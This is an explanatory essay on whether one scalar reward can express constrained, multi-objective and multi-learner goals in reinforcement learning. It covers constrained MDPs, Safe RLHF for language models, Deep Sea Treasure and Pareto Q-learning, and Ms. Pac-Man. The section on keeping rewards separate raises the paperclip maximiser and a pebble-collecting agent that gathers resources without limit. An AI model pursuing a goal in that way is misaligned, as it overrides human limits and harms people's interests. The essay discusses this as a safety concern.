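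In the post, Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis looks too narrow for problems with constraints. He still recommends that researchers prioritize problems with one reward, because constrained problems can be solved mostly with the methods developed for those. He therefore rejects the expressibility claim but partly supports the design claim.

### One fixed reward on a larger state

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, do without moving multipliers altogether. They add to the state a number z, the total violation of the constraint so far, and use the reward

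r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where r is the original reward and z′ is the total after the current step. The penalty function Φ is 0 when there is no violation. Above that, it rises slowly at first and then in a straight line. A step that adds to an existing violation therefore costs reward, and a step that reduces it earns some. When one adds up a whole run, the intermediate penalties cancel, and what remains is the total original reward minus the penalty for the final violation.

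Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the total shortfall in reward over T steps each grow at most roughly in proportion to √T, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states, known rewards and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin. So a single, fixed scalar reward can lead an agent to nearly the best constrained performance if the state includes a running total.

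However, the new reward expresses a slightly different goal. A guard could flip a coin on its first night and then stand forever at the gate or the store, like the hospital robot that tossed a coin once to choose a floor. This guard meets both requirements on average over the coin flip, but it leaves one end unguarded in every run. A reward based on a running total for each end would penalise it heavily, as most owners would probably want. For an owner who cares about each run, the scalar reward may state the goal better than the constraint on expected shares does. The constraint is a real counterexample only if the owner cares about averages across runs.

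Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show how much the kind of constraint matters. They also record the accumulated cost in the state, and they subtract a penalty from the reward when a run exceeds its budget. With an infinite penalty, the agent solves tasks in which no run may exceed the budget, as when an electric car must never run out of charge. For a limit on the average cost, they prove only that a large enough penalty keeps the agent within the limit, and the agent may give up reward unnecessarily. For example, a parcel robot allowed to block corridors for an average of twenty minutes a day could block them for forty minutes one day and not at all the next, but a daily penalty would still count against the first day.

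For two other kinds of limit, on the probability of exceeding the budget and on the average excess, Jiang and colleagues prove that every penalty yields an optimal policy for some limit. They do not prove the converse, that every limit has a penalty that yields an optimal policy for it. Szepesvári's example suggests why the converse matters. A multiplier above 1 yields the best policy for a threshold of 0.2, and one below 1 yields the best policy for thresholds of −0.6 or lower, but neither yields the best policy for a threshold of 0.

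### A second player that sets the reward

Constraints belong to a broader family of goals that concern how often an agent takes each action in each state. In a convex MDP, the designer wants to minimise a convex function of these frequencies, which is a function whose value at the average of two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The family includes imitating an expert's frequencies and exploring a building as evenly as possible. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some of these goals, no fixed Markov reward has the same set of optimal policies.

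They then turn the goal into a game between two players. The first chooses a policy and tries to maximise an ordinary scalar reward. The second sets that reward and changes it in response to the first player's behaviour. Suppose the goal is to explore two rooms evenly, and the first player has so far spent 90% of its time in room A. The second player can set each room's reward, apart from a constant, to minus the natural logarithm of the share of time spent there. The reward is then about 0.11 in room A and 2.30 in room B, so the first player goes to B until the balance changes. In a constrained task, the second player's choices are the multipliers.

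The individual policies need not converge, but if both players use suitable learning methods, the average of their frequencies approaches the optimum. After K rounds of play, the remaining error is at most proportional to 1/√K. The average then gives a single policy. Suppose that in a third of the rounds of the patrol task, the robot shuttles between the station and the gate, and in another third it shuttles between the station and the store. In half of the remaining rounds it stands at the gate, and in the other half it stands at the store. Under the averaged policy, a robot at the gate stays half the time and a robot at the station goes each way equally often, as in the best patrol.

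The paper's title recalls the reward-is-enough hypothesis, and Satinder Singh is a co-author of both papers. Zahavy and colleagues show that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as a component of an algorithm for convex goals, which is good evidence for the design claim. It doesn't support the expressibility claim, because the first player's reward keeps changing and the goal is in the function that guides the second player.

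### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models face a similar conflict when they want answers to be both helpful and harmless. Refusing to answer is usually harmless but rarely helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, they have to weigh help against harm themselves.

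Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to compare answers separately for helpfulness and harm. They used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model, and the harm comparisons, together with labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, to train a cost model. They first stated the goal as the most helpful model that never gives a harmful answer. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, they instead limited the average cost. A multiplier on the cost rose when the average was above the limit and fell when it was below.

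They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model above the original, by about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The judges agreed with each other more often when the questions were separated, 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single overall preference.

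Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the moving multiplier. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than the patrol example, because the tested weights were far apart and a better one may lie between them.

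In theory, a suitable fixed weight should exist. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the model can represent any policy, this penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each weight, which removes the ties that made fixed weights fail in the patrol example. Fixing the multiplier at the correct value then gives the same best policy as the constraint. This adds little support for the expressibility claim, because the drift penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and an ordinary reward does not. But it suggests that the moving multiplier is mainly a way to find the right weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) accordingly replaces it with a fixed penalty.

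Other successors change the constraint or how it is enforced. A limit on average cost allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are mild enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that respond to this problem. HC-RLHF requires safety with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original method to models that also handle images.

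A developer normally releases one model, not a sequence of models whose average behaviour is acceptable, so the warning against stopping the patrol robot's multipliers also applies here. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem with a modified update that provably makes the final policy itself converge.

Researchers have also used constraints to shorten the answers of models that reason step by step, which often write far more than they need to. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise the number of correct answers while limiting average length, so that hard problems can take more space than easy ones. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises length while keeping performance above a threshold.

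In LACONIC, the multiplier sets the size of the penalty for length. It rises when the average answer in a batch is longer than the budget and falls when the average is shorter. Penalizing every token (a word or part of a word) drove the model towards extremely short answers, so Liu and colleagues penalize only the tokens beyond the budget. They also cap the multiplier so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one.

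Training with a budget of 2,000 tokens shortened the answers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from an average of 5,176 tokens to 2,462 on four mathematics benchmarks. Its average accuracy fell only from 51.06% to 50.28%, though on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, it fell from 38.75% to 34.79%. Further training without a length constraint also shortened the answers, to 3,484 tokens, so the constraint accounts for only part of the reduction. That model was less accurate, at 48.40%, and so was one trained with a fixed length penalty, which scored 47.19% with 3,277 tokens. These results favour the adjustable penalty over the fixed one. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the accuracy lost by penalising only the tokens over budget, but it is loose, allowing a loss of about 50 percentage points with this budget and the cap of about 4,000 tokens used in training.

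Combining the reward and constraints before computing advantages can interfere with the multipliers. LACONIC uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the score already includes the constraints, raising one multiplier changes this divisor, which changes the influence of the reward and every other constraint. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, instead compute a separate advantage for the reward and for each constraint, and then apply the multipliers.

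This method kept closer to the constraints and performed the task at least as well in a grid world with lava and a limited battery, a driving benchmark, and a mathematical reasoning task. It also changes the goal somewhat, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The method divides each signal by its own spread, so a constraint that only one answer in the group breaks has as much influence as one that half of them break. The multipliers therefore no longer weigh the costs as the designer originally stated them, and the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

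## Trade-offs left open, with the case of a treasure-hunting submarine

A designer can't always set the weights for a weighted sum, or the threshold for a constraint, before training. The right weights may depend on next year's fuel price. Or a user may be unable to say how many blocked minutes a parcel is worth, but can easily pick from a list of results. In such cases, a learning system can find the possible trade-offs and leave the choice for later.

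Such a list should include only outcomes that no other outcome dominates. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The undominated outcomes form the Pareto front. Moving from one point on the front to another means gaining on one objective and losing on a different one.

### A small ocean with ten treasures

Much of the research on this approach uses Deep Sea Treasure, a game that Peter Vamplew, one of the critics of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, introduced with colleagues in 2011. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep, and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Every step earns −1 on the time reward. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, with the larger ones further away. Reaching one earns its value on the treasure reward and ends the game. Nothing in the game depends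 on chance. In *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) count only 60 squares that the submarine can enter, so a table with about 240 entries covers every move from every square.

The first two columns of this table give the shortest trip to each treasure and the treasure's original value. The third column is used below.

| Steps | Treasure | Average treasure from mixing the shortest and longest trips |
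|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

Among these fixed trips, none dominates another, because every longer trip brings back more. Suppose a designer combines the two rewards by subtracting w units of treasure for each step. The shortest trip then scores 1 − w and the longest scores 124 − 19w. Both score about −5.83 when w is 123/18, or about 6.83. The best of the other eight trips at that w, the one for the treasure of 2, scores −18.5. Lowering w raises the longest trip's score more than any other, and raising w reduces the shortest trip's score less than any other. So one of these two trips always scores highest, and no weights make the submarine fetch any of the eight treasures in between.

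On a graph of treasure against time, these eight trips lie below the straight line that joins the two extremes, so researchers call this front concave. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that weighted sums can pick only two policies in the original game, so it uses a redrawn map on which each treasure is the best choice for roughly a tenth of the possible weights. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists another common version, with ten treasures worth between 0.7 and 23.7, all of which weighted sums can find. This easier version is now the default in a widely used software package, according to the Farama Foundation's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* page. A good result on Deep Sea Treasure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which treasure values the researchers used.

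### What a coin toss does to the front

A defender of weighted sums can reply that nobody needs the trips between the shortest and the longest. If the submarine chooses at random before each dive, taking the longest trip with probability 4/9 and the shortest with probability 5/9, its average trip lasts 4/9 × 19 + 5/9 × 1 = 9 steps and brings back 4/9 × 124 + 5/9 × 1 ≈ 55.7 units of treasure. The fixed nine-step trip brings back only 16. The third column of the table shows that, for each of the eight intermediate trips, a suitable mix brings back more treasure in the same average number of steps.

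Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, explain that mixing two policies can achieve any average result on the line between theirs. If only averages matter and the user accepts a random choice between trips, the front is no longer concave. Mixes of two trips dominate the other eight, and a weighted sum can find both trips in the mix. It still doesn't determine how often to take each, because every mix ties when a time step is weighted 6.83 times as heavily as a unit of treasure. The patrolling robot had the same problem when all its weights were equal.

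The reply fails if the submarine's crew has air for only nine steps. More than half of the mixed dives bring back a treasure of 1, and on the rest the crew suffocates. Van Moffaert and Nowé give a medical example in which one treatment is highly effective but has severe side effects, and another is mild but does little. Assigning patients to the two treatments at random may look good on average yet be unacceptable for each patient.

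Researchers have names for these two ways of valuing outcomes. Let G be the list of returns from one run and u the user's utility function, which turns such a list into one number. The two valuations are

- scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])
- expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

where E stands for the average over runs. The hospital with two floors used SER when it averaged its deliveries first, and ESR when it scored each day.

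One possible utility equals the treasure if the trip lasts at most nine steps, and 0 otherwise. Under SER, the mix has a utility of 55.7, its average treasure, because its average trip lasts exactly nine steps. Under ESR, its utility is 5/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0 ≈ 0.56. The fixed nine-step trip has a utility of 16 under both, because its outcome never varies.

Cassimon and colleagues illustrate SER with a traffic-light controller, which runs repeatedly, and ESR with a search for a good neural network design, which someone runs once before using the result. How often a policy runs helps in choosing between SER and ESR, but it isn't enough to decide, because a doctor may treat thousands of patients while each patient still cares about a single outcome.

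Whether the concave front is a counterexample to the expressibility claim depends on this distinction. If each run counts, it isn't one. Let the state include the number of steps so far, and let the reward be the value of the treasure if the submarine arrives by step nine, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary agent that maximises this reward will fetch the treasure of 16. The theorem that only a weighted sum will do doesn't rule out this reward, because the theorem is about rules that compare policies by their expected returns. So a weighted sum of time and treasure can be a poor reward here even though another scalar reward works.

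If results are averaged over trips, the goal may be to bring back as much treasure as possible while keeping the average trip to at most nine steps. This is a constrained task like those in the previous section, and no scalar reward ranks all policies the way the task does. This mismatch comes from applying a threshold to an average, so it would arise on a front of any shape where the best policy has to mix different outcomes.

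### Learning many policies before anyone chooses

In multi-policy learning, the system computes a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the user picks one afterwards. The simplest method trains an ordinary agent many times, with different weights each time. On the original Deep Sea Treasure, this yields two policies no matter how many weights one tries. Van Moffaert and Nowé's Pareto Q-learning learns the whole set in a single training run.

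It builds on Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, namely the return to expect after taking that action. After each step, Q-learning moves the entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. When returns are lists, there may be no best action. Pareto Q-learning therefore stores two things for each state and action: the average immediate reward, and a set of future returns that don't dominate one another. It repeats these steps:

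1. Choose an action, sometimes at random to explore, and otherwise one whose stored set looks promising.
2. Observe the list of rewards and the next state.
3. Pool all the returns that the table now offers from the next state, and delete every return that another one dominates.
4. Store the remaining returns as the future set for the action just taken, replacing the old set.
5. Update the average immediate reward for that action.

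The returns on offer from action a in state s are then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) ⊕ γND(s, a)

where R is the average immediate reward, ND is the future set, and ⊕ means adding R to every member of the set.

Suppose the submarine has moved one square to the right, and γ = 1. From there it can reach the treasure of 2 in two steps, for a return of (2, −2), with treasure first and time second. Going back for the treasure of 1 also takes two steps, for a return of (1, −2), which the algorithm deletes because (2, −2) dominates it. Nine returns remain. Adding (0, −1) for the first step gives the returns of the nine longer trips in the table. Moving down from the start leads straight to the treasure of 1, so together the two actions offer all ten trips.

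Van Moffaert and Nowé first considered storing one set of returns for each action and updating each return from a matching one in the next state. This fails because returns are added and removed as the estimates improve, so the algorithm can't reliably match them. Storing the immediate reward separately from the set of future returns removes the need for matching.

It also lets the submarine carry out the user's choice. If the user picks (16, −9), the submarine takes an action whose set contains that return, subtracts the immediate reward of (0, −1), and looks for (16, −8) in the next square, then (16, −7), and so on. When γ is below 1, it also has to divide the result by γ at each step. Without such a target, the submarine might choose actions that suit different trade-offs at different squares, and the whole trip might not suit any of them.

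In Van Moffaert and Nowé's experiment on the original game, training with ten different weights produced only the shortest and longest trips. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, but its best version eventually found all ten of the best trade-offs between time and treasure.

Shah and Jeewa (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (multi-objective reinforcement learning). They trained agents with eleven weight settings for 400,000 steps each, and repeated everything ten times. Besides weighted sums, they tested the Chebyshev rule, which judges an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. This rule can in principle choose outcomes on a concave front, but the shortfalls don't add up over time as rewards do, so Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Weighted sums found two of the ten trips, the Chebyshev rule found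 three, and Pareto Q-learning found nine.

The missing trip does not belong on the front, because Shah and Jeewa used a discount factor of 0.9. It reaches the treasure of 24 after thirteen steps, for a discounted value of 24 × 0.9¹² ≈ 6.78. The trip to the treasure of 16 takes only nine steps and is worth 16 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 6.89, so it dominates the longer trip. The front therefore has nine points, and Pareto Q-learning found them all.

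Their results also show that a summary score can be misleading. Researchers usually compare sets of policies by hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area of the outcomes that the set dominates, bounded by a fixed reference point. The full front had a hypervolume of 801.84. Pareto Q-learning scored 801.82, and weighted sums scored 777.66, or 97% of the maximum, even though they found no policies for the treasures between the nearest and the furthest.

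Pareto Q-learning scales poorly because it needs a table with a set of returns for every state and action. Shah and Jeewa could not run it on their second task, in which an agent collects three types of object in a building with four rooms. On that task, the weighted sums did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. Neither method found more than 14 distinct policies from 64 weight settings.

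Neural networks can replace the table. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a single policy network that receives a few random numbers as extra input at the start of each run, and different numbers produce different policies. Training reinforces runs whose returns lie close to the best front found so far and adds a bonus for returns unlike those of other runs. Without the bonus, the submarine in the easier version never got past the two nearest treasures. With the bonus, the network found the full original front in all five training runs, for a hypervolume of 22,855. This is exactly the hypervolume of the ten trips in the table, using a reference point of no treasure and 200 steps. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports an average of 22,845 for an earlier method that also uses one network.

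Single-reward methods remain useful even so. Ropke's doctoral thesis (2026) shows how to break up the search for a Pareto front so that established single-objective methods can do the learning. Like Zahavy and colleagues' method for convex goals, this supports the design claim more than it undermines it, because progress on ordinary reinforcement learning carries over to these problems.

### The case for keeping rewards separate

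Vamplew and his co-authors think designers should still give agents the separate rewards. Their reasons concern engineering and safety, apart from an appeal to the many drives of animals. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, presents these reasons to readers worried about artificial general intelligence that acts against human interests.

They first note that a weighted sum may be unable to find the best compromise. Even when suitable weights exist, they may be hard to find, because a small change in a weight can cause a large change in behaviour. In their own work on avoiding side effects, a single-objective agent needed much more tuning than a multi-objective one to reach a safe policy on some problems.

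Vamplew and colleagues anticipate the reply that a designer can use a cleverer scalar reward, such as one given only for treasure reached within nine steps. But an agent may have to maximise one objective while keeping the total for another above a threshold. That second total may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer can't be sure of the score until the run ends. If the reward arrives only then, learning is slow. When outcomes depend on chance, the state must also include the totals so far, and they ask why an agent that has this information shouldn't use it directly. They grant that slow learning doesn't contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which isn't about speed. Yu and colleagues' reward for constrained tasks also avoids the delay by giving feedback at every step.

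Their argument from changing preferences is harder to answer. An agent trained only on a combined reward has no information about its parts. If the hospital decides that blocked corridors matter twice as much as before, a parcel robot trained this way has to learn from the new reward and performs badly until it has. A robot with a stored set of policies can switch at once. Vamplew and colleagues cite climate change, animal rights and public health as issues on which people's views have shifted quickly.

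But the robot could still maximise a single scalar reward at any given moment. If its sensors measure parcels and blocked minutes separately and its state includes the current weights, it can do this and still adapt to any weights it has trained for. The argument is a good reason to design systems that measure things separately.

Separate estimates also let an agent give the user a clearly more helpful explanation of its choices. It can report that it turned left because this halved the risk of hitting somebody, though it took a few seconds longer, whereas an agent with one combined estimate can report only that turning left scored higher. To give the fuller explanation, an agent has to keep separate estimates, whatever it does with them afterwards.

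The safety argument starts from the pebble collector in "Reward is enough". Silver and colleagues describe with approval how its abilities grow, to the point of founding a corporation that collects pebbles. Vamplew and colleagues liken it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They would add rewards for safety, legality and ethical conduct, so that the agent has to balance collecting pebbles against those aims.

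Using several rewards isn't enough by itself. If the designer takes a weighted sum and the number of pebbles has no limit, enough pebbles will outweigh any fixed amount of harm. The rule for combining the rewards has to prevent that exchange, for instance with a threshold for harm that applies regardless of the number of pebbles. Scalar rewards cannot in general express such a threshold on expected harm, so the practical and theoretical arguments support each other here. But a threshold protects only against harms that somebody thought to measure. One reader of the post asked what splitting the reward into several channels achieves beyond the obvious. Vamplew replied in part that a single reward covering every relevant factor is very difficult to specify, which makes mistakes more likely.

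Separate rewards also have drawbacks. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that multi-objective methods generally need more computation than single-objective ones, and still more with each added objective. The methods are less mature, since they account for less than 1% of research on reinforcement learning.

### Who turns many signals into one

Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of the scalar problem. Vamplew and colleagues report a stronger claim from Sutton, who told them after their 2015 talk on the subject that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

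This point has some merit, because the submarine can take only one route at a time, so something has to settle the trade-off between time and treasure. Vamplew and colleagues recommend agents that settle it with a utility function, which turns each list of returns into one number. They say explicitly that this is also a form of scalarisation. It happens inside the agent, after the separate rewards have arrived, whereas in the ordinary approach the designer combines the rewards beforehand.

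If the user values the outcome of each run, the designer can in principle compute the utility outside the agent and give it a single reward, with whatever memory that requires. This is impossible if the user values the average outcome and the utility is not a weighted sum, because, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, an agent given an already combined reward can aim only for ESR. Sutton's remark therefore applies to a user who judges single runs and has settled on a utility, but not to one who wants an average trip of at most nine steps.

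In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton returned to the question of where rewards come from. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, guided by signals from it such as costs, exam results or health measurements. To decide which signals matter, they propose a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with its user and environment into one scalar reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are with the results, then adjusts the network.

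This proposal includes much of what the critics ask for. It starts from many separate measurements and lets the trade-off differ between users and change over time. Silver and Sutton also address the worry about paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could alter the reward before production gets out of control, though they don't promise this will always work. But the learner still receives one number. Each time the network changes the reward, the learner has to adapt, unless it can also see the measurements and how the network now converts them into a reward. A reward of this type also can't express a goal about averages across runs, however well the network infers what its user wants.

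## Many learners inside one agent

Most of the agents so far had a single learner, even when it learned several policies. An agent can also contain many learners, each with its own reward. Designers have used this arrangement to gather knowledge, split a hard task into easy ones, and make an agent explore. For each design, it matters who sets the trade-off between the rewards, where the agent combines them, and whether a single Markov reward could rank policies in the same order.

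### A robot that learns to answer questions

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) divides a robot's learning among many small learners called demons. Each demon uses its own reward to learn the answer to one question about the robot's future. Sutton and his co-author Doina Precup were later two of the four people who proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

Each question takes the form of a general value function, which works like an ordinary value function but can add up any signal the designer chooses, not only reward. Four functions define it:

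- π, the policy that the question is about
- r, the signal to add up at each step
- γ, the probability in each state that the sum continues
- z, a final amount to add when the sum ends

The answer is the expected value of

r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T) + z(s_T)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow, and the sum ends in state s_T. An ordinary discount factor of 0.9 fits this scheme, because a one in ten chance of ending at each step reduces later rewards by the same amount on average. Only the sum ends, while the robot carries on.

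Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, infrared, magnetic fields and sound, among others. One demon learned to predict how long the robot could drive forward before reaching an obstacle. Its policy π is to always drive forward, r is 1 at every step and z is 0. The continuation probability γ is 1 until the front infrared reading passes a threshold, and then 0. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a prediction of 100 means about three seconds. The robot repeatedly drove forward, reversed and rested, and the demon's predictions became accurate.

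Another demon predicted how many steps the robot would need to stop spinning. The researchers ran the robot on carpet, then with its wheels in the air, and then on a wooden floor. The demon adjusted its predictions after each change.

These two demons only predict, while a control demon also learns a policy that maximises its own signal. All demons learn from the same stream of experience, although the robot can follow only one policy at a time. This requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy while the robot follows another. Each demon learns from the short stretches in which the robot happens to act as that demon's policy would have.

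In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight learned nearly optimal policies. A single demon took about 25,000 steps to learn when the robot followed that demon's policy, so training the eight in turn would have taken twice as long as training them together. All eight demons received the magnetometer reading as input, but only one used it as its reward. This illustrates the earlier point that a sensor reading is a reward only if a learner uses it as one.

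In another experiment, the robot wandered for about eight and a half hours around a pen with a bright light on one side. A control demon then learned from the recorded data how to maximise the reading of the front light sensor. The researchers then placed the robot in the centre of the pen, facing away from the light, and let this demon steer. The robot typically turned at once and drove to the light. The software ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops, though the published tests of learned behaviour used at most eight.

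The robot moved at random during training, and only one of the eight demons controlled it at a time in the tests. Because it never pursued their goals together, nobody had to set a trade-off between them. Each demon predicts or maximises an ordinary scalar return, and the robot as a whole had no main task, so each goal in Horde can be expressed as a scalar reward.

The Critterbot experiment bears more on the abilities claim. Silver and his co-authors expect an agent to acquire knowledge because the knowledge helps it earn its one reward. The Critterbot learned how floors affect its stopping time, even though it had no main reward that this knowledge could help it earn. However, people wrote the demons' questions, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only suggestive comments on how an agent would use the answers.

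### An agent that sets its own subproblems

In Sutton's more recent design, OaK (Options and Knowledge), the agent chooses the questions itself. An option is a way of behaving over several steps, with a rule for when to stop, such as "drive to the charger and stop there".

Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. According to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), an OaK agent learns a skill for controlling or attaining each relevant feature of its state. It builds up its mind by continually setting itself subproblems and solving them with options. It also learns a model of its options' consequences, so that it can plan in large jumps. Sutton gave the example of predicting whether taking a certain job would make one happy.

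The agent still has one main reward. Each subproblem has its own reward, but only as a means to maximizing the main one. OaK is therefore consistent with the reward hypothesis, and it is also a proposal for how one reward could lead to many abilities. The agent would learn skills before it knew which of them would increase the main reward.

Sutton said OaK cannot yet be built and artificial general intelligence may take another five, ten or even twenty years. In the same month, he left Keen Technologies and founded Oak Lab with the researcher Khurram Javed. The lab's goal is an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, as Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

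Researchers have built smaller systems with a similar division of labour. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that plays Atari video games. Its options learn from rewards derived from the agent's internal representation of the game, so they can develop before the agent finds any informative game reward. Only the main network uses the game reward, which it needs to estimate the value of each option and choose between them. An older method, option-critic, trains the options on the game reward, so they have little to learn from when that reward is rare.

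### Ms. Pac-Man, one object at a time

The designs above add extra rewards to the main one, but a designer can also split the main reward into parts. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) does this for Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding four ghosts. A pellet scores 10 points. A power pellet scores 50 and briefly turns the ghosts blue, which lets the player eat them for 200 to 1,600 points each. Fruit scores between 100 and 5,000.

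The game is hard for a single learner because the value of a position depends on which of more than 150 objects are left and where the ghosts are. Van Seijen and colleagues put the number of possible inputs at about 10⁷⁷. The value of one pellet is much easier to estimate because it depends mainly on where Ms. Pac-Man is. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward and value estimate, and had the program choose actions using the sum of these estimates.

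As Ms. Pac-Man explores a maze, the program creates a general value function for every location she reaches. The function gives each action a number between 0 and 1, and the more likely the action is to get her there soon, the higher the number. To build each estimate, the program multiplies the number for an object's current location by the object's worth: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for an ordinary ghost. The researchers added the penalty for ordinary ghosts because the game itself doesn't deduct points for losing a life.

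Suppose moving left gives 0.9 for a pellet's location and 0.05 for a ghost's, and moving right gives 0.5 and 0.01. The total is 9 − 50 = −41 for left and 5 − 10 = −5 for right, so Ms. Pac-Man goes right. When the ghost moves, the program only has to look up the number for its new location.

The program learned close to 1,800 general value functions across the game's four mazes. Each covers about a thousand states, few enough to store in a table.

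| Player | Score from the fixed start | Score from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given the screen image | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

A3C is a standard method with one reward and one value estimate. It trained on 800 million frames of the game, while the new program trained on about 150 million. The random starts were points taken from a human's game.

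This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the reward, because the program also benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the game, for example that each object's value depends on its location. Giving A3C the object positions made little difference, so better input alone does not explain the result. But A3C still had no equivalent of the table for each location.

A simpler experiment comes closer to a fair test. An agent had to collect five fruits, scattered among ten possible places on a ten-by-ten grid. Van Seijen and colleagues trained the same neural network in two ways, once on the total reward and once with a separate reward for each place. The network with separate rewards clearly did better. When they removed the inputs irrelevant to each place, it improved further, while the network with one reward got worse.

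In a last experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues had the program store every sequence of actions that had completed a level without losing a life. The program repeated these sequences whenever it reached the same level again, and in fewer than 3,000 games it scored 999,990 points, the highest score the game can display. The human record was 266,330. They acknowledge that the result depends on the game always starting and unfolding in the same way. It therefore reflects memorisation more than the value of separate rewards.

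### How correct estimates can add up to a wrong total

Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents of this type earlier, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each learner reports its value for every possible action, and an arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars showed that the resulting policy can be the best one or a poor one, depending on what each learner assumes about the agent's later actions.

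*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example that also works for the parcel robot. Suppose the robot has time for only one delivery, to the upper or the lower floor, and either delivery earns a reward of 1. It can also wait for a step, which earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One learner receives the reward for the upper floor, and another receives the reward for the lower floor.

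If each learner uses Q-learning, it calculates values as if the robot will next take the action that learner values most. The learner for the upper floor therefore values waiting at 0.9, as if the robot will go up on the next step, and the learner for the lower floor also values waiting at 0.9, as if the robot will go down.

| Action | Upper-floor learner | Lower-floor learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
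| Go up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

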